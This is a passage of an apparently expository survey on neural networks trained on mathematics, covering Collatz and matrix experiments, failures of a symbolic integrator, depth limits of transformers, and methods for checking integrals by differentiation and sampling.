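The prediction that bases divisible by 3 should need fewer examples came from how digits carry. Computing 3n + 1 means tripling each digit, adding the carry from the digit to its right, and passing a new carry to the left. In base 6, the digit 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, depending on whether the incoming carry is 0, 1 or 2, and it passes on 2 in each case. In base 8, the same digit passes on 1 if the incoming carry is 0 and 2 otherwise, so in some numbers the last digit affects the first. When 3 divides the base, the carry never travels further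 than one place.

The networks needed about 400 training numbers in base 6 to reach 90% accuracy, compared with about 6,000 in base 8, although base 6 had been expected to need more because its inputs are longer. When 5n + 1 replaced 3n + 1, the easy bases became 10 and 20, again as predicted. These predictions are stronger evidence than a rule fitted to known answers, because the experiments could have contradicted them. However, they cover only how much data a network needs, not which answer it gives.

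### Wrong matrices that are nearly right

The third group of tasks involves matrices of decimal numbers. A symmetric matrix M stretches space along perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, by factors called eigenvalues. Diagonalising M means finding both. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and the corresponding eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each scaled to length 1.

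Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, trained a network to diagonalise 5 × 5 matrices. An answer counted as correct if the predicted eigenvectors turned the original matrix into a diagonal matrix of the predicted eigenvalues, to within 5%. The network succeeded on 92.0% of 50,000 matrices, but its eigenvalues were within 1% of the true ones in 99.9% of cases, and its eigenvectors nearly always had length 1. A network for 6 × 6 matrices was right only 43% of the time, though its eigenvalues were just as accurate. Failures usually occurred because the eigenvectors were not quite perpendicular.

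This makes failures easy to detect. The condition number of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector divided by the smallest. It is 1 when the columns are perpendicular and of length 1, and larger when they tilt towards each other. In two dimensions, tilting one unit-length column 2.5 degrees from perpendicular towards the other gives 1.045. Using 1.045 as the threshold for H's condition number, Charton correctly separated successes from failures in 99.3% of cases, while always predicting success would have been right in 92%. The paper doesn't mention a separate test set for choosing the threshold, but an earlier network in *Linear algebra with transformers* (Charton, 2021) had nearly the same threshold, between 1.035 and 1.04.

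For matrix inversion, the input alone predicts failure. The inverse of a matrix M is the matrix P for which PM is the identity, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. One network's answers passed this test for 89.0% of matrices, but 98.2% of its answers were within 5% of the true inverse. An answer can be close to the true inverse and still fail the test. For example, if M has 1 and 0.001 on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, its inverse has 1 and 1,000 on the diagonal. If the network answers 10 and 1,000, its total error is less than 1% of the inverse's size. But with that answer as P, PM has 10 and 1 on the diagonal, which is far from the identity.

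The condition number of this M is 1,000. Matrices with large condition numbers magnify small errors in any numerical method. Charton found that, without running the network, predicting success whenever the condition number of M was below 62 was correct in 98.0% of cases. Neither threshold saves much work, since a few matrix multiplications are enough to check the answer directly. The thresholds are more useful for explaining failures, because they link most of them to one known cause.

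### Which matrices to train on

A network's training matrices determine whether it works on other kinds of matrices. The obvious way to make a random symmetric matrix is to draw its entries independently, and the eigenvalues of large matrices made this way follow a semicircle-shaped curve. Charton compared this with drawing the eigenvalues from other distributions, including the bell-shaped Gaussian and the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values. The table gives the percentage of 5 × 5 matrices whose eigenvalues the networks predicted correctly. In the positive sets, every eigenvalue is the absolute value of a draw from the semicircle distribution.

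| Trained on | Tested on semicircle | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | 100 | 34 | 36 | 39 | 1 |
| Uniform | 93 | 100 | 76 | 70 | 92 |
| Gaussian | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Laplace | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Positive | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 100 |

Networks trained on matrices with Gaussian or Laplace eigenvalues succeeded on every test set. They mastered semicircle matrices after 2.4 and 2.7 million examples, compared with 3.6 million for the network trained on semicircle matrices.

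Charton points out that the semicircle and uniform distributions have a maximum, so networks trained on them never see very large eigenvalues. That can't be the whole explanation, because the uniform network solved 92% of positive matrices and the semicircle network only 1%. How often the training matrices have all positive eigenvalues may matter as much. When a matrix's entries are independent, this almost never happens because the eigenvalues tend to spread out on both sides of zero, whereas five independent eigenvalues are all positive in 1 case out of 32.

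Only 0.4% of the 8 × 8 training matrices, about 140,000 of 36 million, had all positive eigenvalues. The network's success on matrices of this kind shows that it had learned more than the typical cases. Charton argues that this success also rules out interpolation between memorized examples, but the network had still seen many such matrices in training.

The best training distribution is hard to guess. More balanced data helped with the GCD until the balance was complete, and it ruined the Collatz networks in odd bases. Charton tested whether Gaussian and Laplace data help because they contain more difficult cases. The results for inverting symmetric matrices contradict this explanation, because the network trained on uniform data generalized as well as the others even though its data had the fewest difficult cases. For integration, researchers have compared different generators, but the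 effects of gradual changes in the data are less clear.

### What a rule leaves open

Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood if knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour. With the list of divisors, someone can predict the network's answer, right or wrong, for almost any pair of numbers up to a million without knowing its mechanisms. That is more than anyone can predict from the circuits found in formula-writing networks. Charton tested the rule only within the range of the training data, so it may not hold for larger numbers.

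Many computations could produce the same answers. Charton concludes that his networks learn a sieve, because each new prime splits the existing groups of pairs into multiples and non-multiples. The sieve describes the order in which the answers change, but he did not look for the groups inside the network. He also found similar results with recurrent networks, which must move information between digits without attention heads, so a rule that fits all these networks can't describe what is particular to any of them. Darade and Thorat's experiments on digit extraction are another reason for caution, because their networks' answers matched a known formula almost perfectly, but the quotient in that formula did not travel along the route they tested.

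By contrast, Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, found a formula in a network's weights. The network took 128 numbers derived from an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, and predicted with more than 99% accuracy whether the equation had finitely many rational solutions (rank 0) or infinitely many (rank 1). The most informative neuron's input weights closely matched those in a formula that number theorists already use for this purpose, with a correlation of 0.95. High accuracy alone would not have revealed this match, which covers one neuron and not the whole network.

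Rules can still guide a search inside the network. Barez and colleagues note that non-mechanistic methods can help with mechanistic analysis. A researcher who knows the list of divisors can look for separate signals for 2 and 5, then replace the signal for 2 to see whether the answer changes from 10 to 5. In the Collatz networks, the obvious quantities to look for are k and k′. Charton asks in his slides whether probes could recover more than the networks' answers show.

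The choice of base would matter for such probes. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that a probe could read the last four binary digits of a number perfectly from an untrained base-8 network, because the last two base-8 digits already contain them. Odd bases would be a better test. In base 27, for instance, the remainder after dividing by 8 is

d₀ + 3d₁ + d₂ + 3d₃ + … (mod 8),

where d₀ is the last digit, d₁ the one before it, and so on. This is modular addition with many terms, so researchers could check whether the network represents it as waves, as the modular addition networks do.

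### Why integration has no such rule

Nobody has found a comparable rule for a network that integrates. One reason is that errors are harder to compare. Dividing each wrong answer by the right one helped explain the Collatz networks' errors, because the result was repeatedly 2, 4 or 2/3. Two formulas have no such obvious ratio or distance. Charton's 2021 paper cites the lack of a measure of distance between problems as a reason generalization in mathematics is difficult to study.

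Differentiating the wrong answer could be a partial substitute. Suppose a network gives the integral of x² sin(x) as −x² cos(x) + 2x sin(x) + cos(x), where the last term should be 2cos(x). The derivative is x² sin(x) + sin(x), which exceeds the integrand by sin(x) because the answer is missing a cos(x). If researchers collected thousands of such differences, they might find that a few kinds of mistake cause most of them.

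Researchers would also need a way to sort the inputs. Software can sort all possible inputs by GCD or loop length, and a single class can explain thousands of answers. Integrals could be sorted, for example, by the length of the solution, the functions that Liouville's theorem allows in it, or the method a textbook would use, but researchers don't know which of these, if any, affects the network's answers. Many integrands also fit more than one class, and a solution can take several equivalent forms, whereas each pair of numbers has only one GCD, written in only one way.

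Finally, the best integrators make few mistakes on problems from their own generators. In the Collatz study, weaker networks were more informative, and the base-3 and base-11 networks revealed the first classes. Saving an integrator at many points during training would give weaker versions of it with little extra work. If its accuracy rose in steps, the integrals it learned at each step would be natural candidates for classes.

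## Where trained integrators fail

Integrators make few mistakes on problems from their own generators, but small changes to those problems can cause many. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) made such changes systematically to test the network that Lample and Charton released, which had learned from all three generators. On the published test sets, at least one of its ten best candidates was right for 95.6% of forward problems and more than 99% of the others.

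Welleck and colleagues checked each candidate antiderivative by differentiating it in SymPy, and counted it as correct if SymPy timed out. They left out problems with hyperbolic functions, which SymPy is bad at simplifying.

### The right function with the wrong number

The network correctly integrates 26x⁴² as 26x⁴³/43, but its top answer for 88x⁴² is 8x⁴³ instead of 88x⁴³/43. It also gets 30cos(39x) right, but for 17cos(83x) it gives sin(83x)/17 instead of 17sin(83x)/83.

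To see how common such errors are, the researchers drew coefficients up to 100 for seven simple functions. The table gives the percentage of problems with no correct answer among the network's top 1, 10 or 50 candidates.

| Integrand | What happens to the coefficients | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ log(k₂x) | Copied | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k₁x | k₁/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k₁x⁴² | k₁/43 | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0 |
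| k₁ exp(k₂x) | k₁/k₂ | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| k₁ sin(k₂x) | k₁/k₂ | 29.7 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| k₁ cos(k₂x) | k₁/k₂ | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| k₁ tan(k₂x) | k₁/k₂ | 24.2 | 17.4 | 13.9 |

The integral of k₁ log(k₂x) is k₁x(log(k₂x) − 1), so the network only has to copy the coefficients to the right places. Halving a coefficient is also easy, but the network fails when it has to divide by a less familiar divisor.

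*AlphaIntegrator* (Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, 2024) provides some support for this explanation. Its network only chooses the integration steps, and an exact program carries them out, so the network never has to divide. With five candidates per step, it failed on none of the cosines and 0.2% of the sines. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the coefficients went up to 50 instead of 100. The network also failed on 14.1% of the tangents, so division can't be the only difficulty.

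The coefficients were not unusually large for the training data, where 99.4% of the positive integers in a sample were below 100. Results were worse for larger coefficients, and the failure rate approached 100% for some functions.

Welleck and colleagues also altered validation problems that the network had solved. Multiplying the integrand by a whole number up to 100 made the top answer wrong in 16.3% of cases, although this only multiplies the integral by the same number. Adding eˣ to the integrand made the top answer wrong in 3.3% of cases, and adding log(x) in 5.3%.

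### An automatic search for failures

The researchers then wrote a program, SAGGA, that finds failures by simulated evolution. It starts from a few seed problems and repeats four steps:

1. It makes random changes to the expression trees, such as replacing a leaf with another integer.
2. It runs the network on the altered problems and scores them. A problem that the network solves scores zero, and in the basic version shorter failures score higher than longer ones.
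3. It adds the highest-scoring problems to an archive.
4. It groups similar problems together and picks the best from each group as the next seeds, so that the search doesn't keep finding the same failure.

Most searches needed only three or four rounds to collect 1,000 failures. Because SAGGA looks for failures, its results don't measure how often the network fails in general, but they show what kinds of mistake it makes.

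One of the searches changed only the integers in simple polynomials, and it found that the network cannot reliably integrate a constant. The network integrates −103 as −103x, but for −104 it writes

x² + 2x − (x + 25)²,

which simplifies to −48x − 625. For −136 it writes x² − x(x + 130) + 2x, and for −33 it writes x² + x − (x + 16)². The derivatives of these answers are −128 and −31. Welleck and colleagues suggest that writing such long expressions makes it harder for the network to follow the simple rule that k integrates to kx.

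Each of the three answers would be right with one integer changed: 25 to 53, 130 to 138, and 16 to 17. The squares cancel as they should, but the remaining coefficient is wrong. The network may have learned such forms from backward generation, which can draw a function like x² + 2x − (x + 25)² and pair it with its derivative, −48.

The network also gets the constant wrong when it integrates 2x⁴² + 22. After simplification, its answer is 2x(x⁴² + 469)/43, whose derivative is 2x⁴² + 938/43. The x⁴² term is right, but the constant is about 21.8 instead of 22. The network integrates 2x⁴² + 21 correctly.

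Other failures come from problems the network could not have solved. The integral of 169sin(4x)/x requires a special function, which the training data did not contain, and the network wrote 169log(x²)/8 − 169cos(4x)/4. For −100xˣ, which has no elementary integral, it gave −50x², the integral of −100x. SAGGA also listed −x² + x + log(4)tan(2x²) as a failure close to a problem the network had solved, but this integrand almost certainly has no elementary integral either. These failures are weak evidence of how well the network integrates, but they show that it gives an answer even when it cannot produce a correct one.

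### Sums and longer formulas

The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a solver that can integrate two functions should be able to integrate their sum. The network integrates x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ correctly when given each one separately. For x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴, its top answer is the single term x²⁰⁵/205, which matches neither power term in the correct integral.

Welleck and colleagues built 1,000 sums of each kind from problems the network had solved individually. The table gives the percentage of sums for which the network's top answer was wrong.

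| Terms in the sum | Two terms | Three terms | Four terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers xᶜ and x^(1/c), with c up to 1,000 | 84.9 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Simple functions with coefficients up to 100 | 29.2 | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| Validation problems | 15.0 | 43.6 | 79.2 |

Checking 50 candidates lowered the failure rate for pairs to 70.8% for powers, 8.6% for simple functions and 6.8% for validation problems.

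The result for powers is the most dramatic but also the hardest to interpret, since most of the exponents were much larger than the integers in the training data. The validation problems are a better test of addition, because the researchers used only short ones to keep the sums no longer than the training problems. The network solved 85% of the pairs, so it can often integrate a sum. But if each term had the same independent chance of going wrong, a 15% failure rate for pairs would imply about 28% for sums of four. The actual failure rate was 79.2%, so the terms seem to interfere with each other, or the length of the answer causes additional errors.

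Length certainly matters. When the researchers let the generator use more than the 15 operators allowed in training, the top answer failed more and more often:

| Operators | Top answer wrong (%) | All ten candidates wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.7 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 17.2 | 7.2 |
| 30 | 37.1 | 24.4 |
| 35 | 59.2 | 49.0 |

The decline is gradual, so the network can handle formulas somewhat larger than those it was trained on.

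### Confidently wrong

A trained integrator can return a wrong answer because the network gives the right answer too low a probability (a model error) or because beam search misses a right answer that the network gives a high probability (a search error). A better search would fix only search errors.

To distinguish search errors from model errors, Welleck and colleagues ran a beam search with 500 candidates on problems of the form k₁ exp(k₂x). When all 500 were wrong, the top candidate had an average probability of 94%, and all 500 together accounted for 99.4%. Any correct answer that the search missed must therefore have been very improbable under the model, so these are model errors.

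When the 500 candidates included a right answer, it was often near the bottom of the list, where probabilities were only a few in a million. Checking all 500 reduced the failure rate on these problems from about 30% to about 3%. The top candidate's average probability was 0.92 when the list included a right answer, and almost the same when every candidate was wrong. A user therefore can't tell from the network's confidence whether it can solve a problem.

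The researchers also found that when the network's top answer to an ordinary forward problem was wrong, the network had given the reference answer a lower probability than its own in 91.6% of cases. When all ten candidates were wrong, the reference answer had a lower probability than even the tenth candidate in 65.2% of cases. A perfect search would still have failed in those cases, unless the network gave a higher probability to another form of the right answer, which the researchers did not check in this test.

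### What the failures suggest about the method

None of these tests looked inside the network, so any conclusion about its method is an inference from its answers.

Many of the wrong answers contain the right functions but the wrong numbers. In these answers, cosines correctly become sines and x⁴² becomes a multiple of x⁴³. The integral of 132ˣ is given as 132ˣ/(1 + log(132)), but the divisor should be log(132). Charton's matrix networks also made errors close to the right answer. The network may recognize the general form of an integral and then fill in the numbers by a less reliable process. This would explain why it succeeds on k₁ log(k₂x), where it only has to copy the numbers.

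The network can integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately but not their sum. Failures like this suggest that it does not integrate term by term. More likely, it works out the answer from the integrand as a whole, with the terms interfering with each other.

*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal et al., 2026) reports interference of this kind in small transformers trained on arithmetic. When sorting four numbers, the networks sometimes mixed up the digits of two similar ones, so 5293 and 5241 might become 5291 and 5243. The exponent 205 could have arisen the same way, with 20 from 209 and 5 from 765, but one example is not enough to tell.

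Zhao and colleagues argue that their networks learned whichever statistical links between input and output were easiest to pick up, rather than a procedure. When adding four numbers, the networks learned the leading digit of the sum first, whereas people start with the units and carry. Each number's leading digit gives some information about the leading digit of the sum, but its units digit alone gives none about the sum's units digit. When the researchers replaced the leading digit of the sums with a random one during training, the networks did not learn the other digits at all. An integrator that learned this way might pick up general forms early, since they recur in millions of examples, and exact coefficients late or never, but no one appears to have tested this.

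Welleck and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call speculation. Even a huge training set contains few examples of any one family, such as k₁ cos(k₂x). Many procedures fit those few examples, and training does not necessarily produce the simplest one. If this explanation is right, more examples of each family could fix many of the errors. But that improvement would not show whether the network had learned the rule or only a closer approximation to it.

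### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Long formulas could also be difficult for a more fundamental reason. To evaluate ((2 + 3) × 4 − 1) × 5, a person starts with the innermost brackets and works outwards, so deeper nesting takes more steps. A transformer that answers directly has the same number of layers however deep the nesting is.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on what such a network can do. The task is to evaluate an expression made of numbers, brackets and the four arithmetic operations, modulo a prime p. Each number is then a single token, so large numbers don't add to the difficulty. If the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as the theorem assumes, then for any number of layers L and any polynomial Q, there is a length n such that no transformer with L layers and vectors of at most Q(n)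 entries can evaluate every expression of up to n tokens without intermediate steps.

Both classes are defined by circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it, using gates that check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input. In NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

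The proof shows that TC⁰ circuits can compute anything a transformer of this kind can, and that evaluating arithmetic expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹. One of the hardest problems in NC¹ is deciding whether a nested logical formula is true, and arithmetic can express such formulas. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not a" is 1 − a and "a and b" is a × b. So if a fixed number of transformer layers were enough for arithmetic, every problem in NC¹ would be in TC⁰.

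Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but this is unproved. The theorem also assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network, measured in bits, is proportional to the logarithm of n. This assumption may not matter much, because functions in TC⁰ can approximate any transformer with a fixed number of layers extremely closely, according to *Let Me Think!* (2025). *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that if the precision does not grow with n, these transformers can only solve problems in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰.

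Writing out intermediate steps removes the obstacle. Feng and colleagues proved that, for any given length n, a five-layer transformer whose vector size does not depend on n can evaluate expressions of that length if it writes down each step. Each token it writes becomes part of its next input, so the number of successive operations grows with the length of the derivation.

Their experiments are consistent with this. Three-layer networks that wrote out the steps were almost perfect on expressions with four to six operators and on three other tasks. Networks with three to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60% across the tasks, and their accuracy fell as the problems grew. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a similar result for small transformers that multiply long sequences of elements of a finite group. They were right at every length when they wrote out the steps, but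 without the steps their accuracy collapsed once the input was too long for their number of layers.

The theorem's implications for integration are less clear. It does not specify how large n has to be, so a six-layer network might handle any formula that people would want to integrate. An integrator can also avoid some evaluation. If a complicated constant multiplies the integrand, for example, the integrator can copy the constant into the answer without working out its value.

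The value of a constant sometimes changes the form of an integral. The integral of xᵃ is xᵃ⁺¹/(a + 1), except when a = −1, where it is log(x). If a is itself a long nested expression, a solver using this rule must check whether it equals −1. Lample and Charton had simplified their data, so this difficulty did not arise when their network was trained.

The growing failure rate between 15 and 35 operators is only weak evidence for a limit set by network depth, because the network had never trained on such large problems and that alone could explain the failures. A better test would be to train networks with different numbers of layers on formulas with 35 operators. If depth is the obstacle, the shallow networks should fail even though they trained on formulas of that size.

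### Davis's objections

Davis criticized Lample and Charton's claims in December 2019, soon after their paper appeared, without running any tests. He objected that the comparison with Mathematica was unrepresentative and that whole classes of problems were missing, such as integrands that need simplifying first, those with letters for constants, and those whose integrals are special functions.

Davis conceded that some of this is easy to fix. Lample and Charton could add disguised expressions to the training data, run a simplifier on each problem, and extend the generators to special functions. The generators that Barket, England and Gerhard later built close some of the gaps. Davis also acknowledged that finding a short integral for a very long expression is impressive, but he wanted the claim restricted to functions of x whose integrals are much shorter and contain no constants other than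 the integers from −5 to 5. The limit on constants goes too far, because simplification produces larger integers and the network handles many of them.

Welleck and colleagues later tested sums of validation problems, which are close to the missing sums of forward and backward problems, and found them harder, as he had suspected. His suspicion about the order of factors in derivatives remains untested.

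Davis also objects that the network depends on the software it is supposed to beat. Software differentiates and simplifies the network's training examples, integrates the forward problems, and checks the answers. Fixing the gaps would make the network even more dependent. The best reply is that backward generation needs no integrator, and that the forward-trained network solved some problems that SymPy could not. The network therefore adds something to the software it depends on. Shafiq and colleagues agree with Davis that such networks do not replace computer algebra, and add that most users would not want to give up its guarantee of exact results.

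Davis's most serious objection is that the network cannot indicate when a function has no elementary integral. If someone makes a small change to a backward problem, the new function almost certainly has no elementary integral, but the network still returns a formula. Davis argues that on a test set of long random functions, the network would be wrong nearly every time, while Mathematica would return no answer or time out. If a wrong answer is worse than none, Mathematica would do far better. The original comparison hid this difference because, as Barket and colleagues note, it counted both timeouts and wrong answers as failures, although only the networks gave wrong answers.

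An outside check can reject every candidate and report that the network found nothing. This keeps wrong answers from reaching the user but does not show whether an elementary integral exists. Davis also warns that checking means comparing two very complicated expressions, which again requires a powerful simplifier. To learn to recognize functions without an elementary integral, the network would need examples of them. The test that Barket, England and Gerhard took from the Risch algorithm could supply some, though no generator can cover every case.

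### Tests of newer models

No one appears to have repeated the full set of Welleck's tests on a more recent end-to-end integrator. Shafiq and colleagues list a 2023 replication of Lample and Charton's work with more data and narrower limits on the formulas, but no new study of its failures. The most recent evidence about the original network comes from the *Func-JEPA* test, where it had trouble with larger coefficients.

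Networks for symbolic regression have similar problems. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) compared five pretrained transformers with a program that searches for a formula from scratch. The program recovered just over 45% of the formulas, and all five transformers did significantly worse. Most of the transformers lost accuracy outside the range of their training data. One of the five was NeSymReS, the network in which van Breda and Acar looked for circuits. Rescaling or shifting the data could stop NeSymReS from recovering even y = x².

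*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) is the closest thing to a modern retest, and it uses general-purpose language models. It turns 100 university-level problems, including 30 integrals and 23 differential equations, into 35,368 variants. Some variants contain extra letters, so that x²eˣ becomes x²e^(Fx). Others have numbers of up to ten digits in place of the letters. In a further group, the number 1 is written as an expression such as sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax), much like the example Davis used against Lample and Charton.

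The table gives the percentage solved by some of the models, without running code, and by SymPy.

| Solver | Original problems | Extra letters | Extra numbers | Disguised 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 |
| SymPy | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 21.9 |

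All the models did worse on the variants, and GPT-4o lost three-quarters of its score on the disguised 1s. Length alone does not explain the drop. Replacing every added letter with a 1 sometimes cut a model's score by half or more, even though this adds only a few characters and leaves the problem mathematically unchanged.

The three strongest models held up much better than the others, and they scored far higher than SymPy on the disguised 1s. SymPy failed to recognize two of the five harder identities as equal to 1, although Davis had written that rule-based systems simplify such expressions quite easily. Mathematica might have done better. SymPy's perfect score on the original problems means little, because Shalyt and colleagues had used computer algebra systems to select them.

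These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably do better. The three strongest produce long chains of reasoning before answering, so their results do not show that a network could do as well end-to-end.

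## Checking an answer without trusting the network

Welleck and colleagues found that the network's confidence does not indicate whether its answer is right. Ordinary software can test the answer without access to the network. For an integral, a program differentiates the answer, subtracts the integrand, and checks whether the result is zero. For a differential equation, it substitutes the answer for y and checks whether the equation holds.

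### Differentiation and substitution

Comparing an answer with the reference solution would be simpler, but it would reject some correct answers. The reference solution of xy′ − y + x = 0 is x log(c/x). Lample and Charton note that their network might write x log(c) − x log(x), which SymPy can show to be equal. It might also write cx − x log(x), which describes the same family of solutions but is a different function for any given c. They therefore substitute. If y = cx − x log(x), then y′ = c − log(x) − 1, and

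xy′ − y + x = (cx − x log(x) − x) − (cx − x log(x)) + x = 0.

Everything cancels, whatever c is, so the answer is correct.

The network gave sin(83x)/17 as the integral of 17cos(83x). The derivative of this answer is (83/17)cos(83x), and subtracting the integrand leaves −(206/17)cos(83x). At x = 0 this is about −12.1, so the answer is wrong. A nonzero difference at one point is enough to reject an answer, but accepting an answer requires the difference to be zero everywhere.

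Substitution shows that an answer solves the equation, but not that it includes all the solutions. For example, y = 0 solves 3xy cos(x) − √(9x² sin²(x) + 1) y′ + 3y sin(x) = 0 because every term contains y or y′. It therefore passes the check that Lample and Charton describe, although their network gave the full family of solutions. A stricter check would also require the answer to contain the right number of independent constants.

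### Why testing for zero is hard

The difference between a derivative and an integrand can be a long formula that equals zero without looking like it. In the late 1960s, Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every function in a certain class, whether it is zero for all x. The class consists of functions built from x, the rational numbers, π and log(2) by addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition with the sine, the exponential and the absolute value.

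The absolute value matters because |f| − f is zero everywhere exactly when f is never negative. A program that could always recognize zero could therefore also decide whether a function ever becomes negative. *Undecidable problems*, a survey published in 2012 (*Undecidable problems* (2012)), sketches why that is impossible. It relies on a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970: no program can decide, for every polynomial p with integer coefficients, whether p = 0 has a solution in whole numbers. Consider the function

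−2 + 4p² + G · (sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πxₙ)),

where G is a polynomial that is always positive and grows very quickly. The sines are all zero only when every x is a whole number. If p = 0 has a whole-number solution, the function equals −2 there. If it has none, a suitable G keeps the function above 1 everywhere. Deciding whether the function ever becomes negative would thus settle whether p = 0 has a solution. A further step replaces the n variables with functions of a single x.

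According to *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025), a history of the field, Richardson's use of the absolute value was somewhat controversial at the time. Lample and Charton's formulas have no absolute value operator, but they can express |f| as √(f × f). With no limit on length, they therefore include undecidable cases. A perfect checker would have to decide, for instance, whether 0 is an integral of |f| − f.

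Even constants cause trouble. Nobody knows a method that decides, for all rational numbers r, s and t, whether

e^(e^r) + e^s + t = 0.

Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, would rule out coincidences of this kind and make the question decidable. *What is a closed-form number?* explains that Richardson also described a procedure for constants that always gives the right answer if it finishes. According to *Calcium* (2020), which presents software for exact arithmetic, apparently no one has implemented the procedure in full.

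Whether a function has an elementary integral can depend on such constants. *Integration in finite terms and exponentially algebraic functions* (2025) gives the example of P(e, π) exp(x²), where P is a polynomial with rational coefficients. This function has an elementary integral only if P(e, π) = 0, and nobody knows whether any nonzero P satisfies this equation.

Checking can still work, because most differences that arise in practice are much simpler than the ones in the proof. The difficulty is also mostly in proving that two functions are equal. If two continuous functions differ, evaluating them precisely enough at enough points will eventually reveal it, but no number of evaluations can prove that they are equal.

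### Simplification and sampling

The usual way to confirm that a difference is zero is to simplify it. SymPy applies known identities, such as sin²(x) + cos²(x) = 1, and accepts the answer if the result is 0. If every rewriting step is valid, this method never accepts a wrong answer, but it can reject a right one when it misses an identity. Welleck and colleagues acknowledge that their results may include such errors. In their preliminary tests, simplifying the derivative and the integrand separately before subtracting tended to reduce timeouts.

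Shafiq and colleagues share Davis's concern that checking an answer requires a good simplifier, and add that checking by differentiation isn't always possible. If a network writes an answer in a needlessly complicated form, the checking program may need more identities to confirm it.

Sampling evaluates the difference at a number of points instead. It is fast and catches most wrong coefficients, but rounding can make it accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. The network's integral of 2x⁴² + 22 has the derivative 2x⁴² + 938/43, which is too small by about 0.19. At x = 1, the integrand is 24 and the derivative is 23.81, so the error is easy to detect. At x = 10, both are about 2 × 10⁴², too close to distinguish in ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits. Rounding there can also make the derivative of a correct answer differ from the integrand by around 10²⁶. A checker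 that requires a small absolute difference may therefore reject the correct answer, while one that scales its tolerance to the size of the numbers will accept the wrong one.

More digits usually help, but some formulas need thousands. *Calcium* gives the example exp(−e^(−e^N)), which is never exactly 1. For N = 10, it differs from 1 only after more than 9,500 decimal places, so a checker using fewer digits would wrongly accept x as the integral of this constant.

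The choice of sample points also matters. The function |x| − x is zero at every positive x, so a test that uses only positive numbers would wrongly identify it as zero everywhere. A sensible checker would use sampling to reject wrong answers quickly and simplification to confirm the rest. If an answer is neither rejected nor confirmed, the checker should report it as unconfirmed.

### Timeouts and the cost of checking

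Simplification can run for a very long time, so checkers need a time limit and a rule for answers that exceed it. Welleck and colleagues gave SymPy one second per candidate. They generally counted timeouts as correct, which favours the network, especially when it has many attempts, because one timeout among 50 candidates is enough to mark a problem as solved. When they tested sums of validation problems with 50 candidates per problem, timeouts were so common that they stopped counting them as correct.

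They also measured the total time needed to check the answers to 3,000 sums of powers of x, such as x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴. The checker stopped on each problem as soon as it found a correct candidate. In the worst case, every candidate uses its full second.

| Candidates per problem | Measured time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 10 | 28 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| 50 | 2.25 hours | 41.7 hours |

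With 50 candidates, the average was 2.7 seconds per problem. That is acceptable for someone with a single integral to solve, but testing a network on a million problems would take about a month on one processor. A wider beam takes longer, although it often finds answers that greedy decoding misses. The integrands here were also very short. SymPy could take much longer to simplify long formulas with nested functions, and a one-second limit would leave more of them undecided.

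### Answers that are right on only part of the line

An answer can pass the derivative test and still be wrong for some values of x, for example when the checker simplifies a root incorrectly. The derivative of √(x²) is x/√(x²), which is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. A checker that replaces √(x²) with x would accept √(x²) as an integral of 1 everywhere, although this is correct only for positive x.

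Roots also affect the ten equivalent solutions that Lample and Charton found in one beam. Two of them were

9√x √(1/log(x)) / √(c + 2x) and 9 / (√(c/x + 2) √log(x)).

The two formulas are equal for x > 1 and c > 0. For x = ½ and c = −2, both contain square roots of negative numbers. With the usual convention for complex roots, the first gives about 7.64 and the second about −7.64. Both still solve the differential equation, because changing the sign of any solution gives another solution. Accepting both after a substitution check is therefore correct, but a program that merged the square roots to prove them equal would be wrong.

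Logarithms raise a similar problem. For −x² + x + log(4) tan(x), the network's answer was

−x³/3 + x²/2 − log(4) log(cos(x)).

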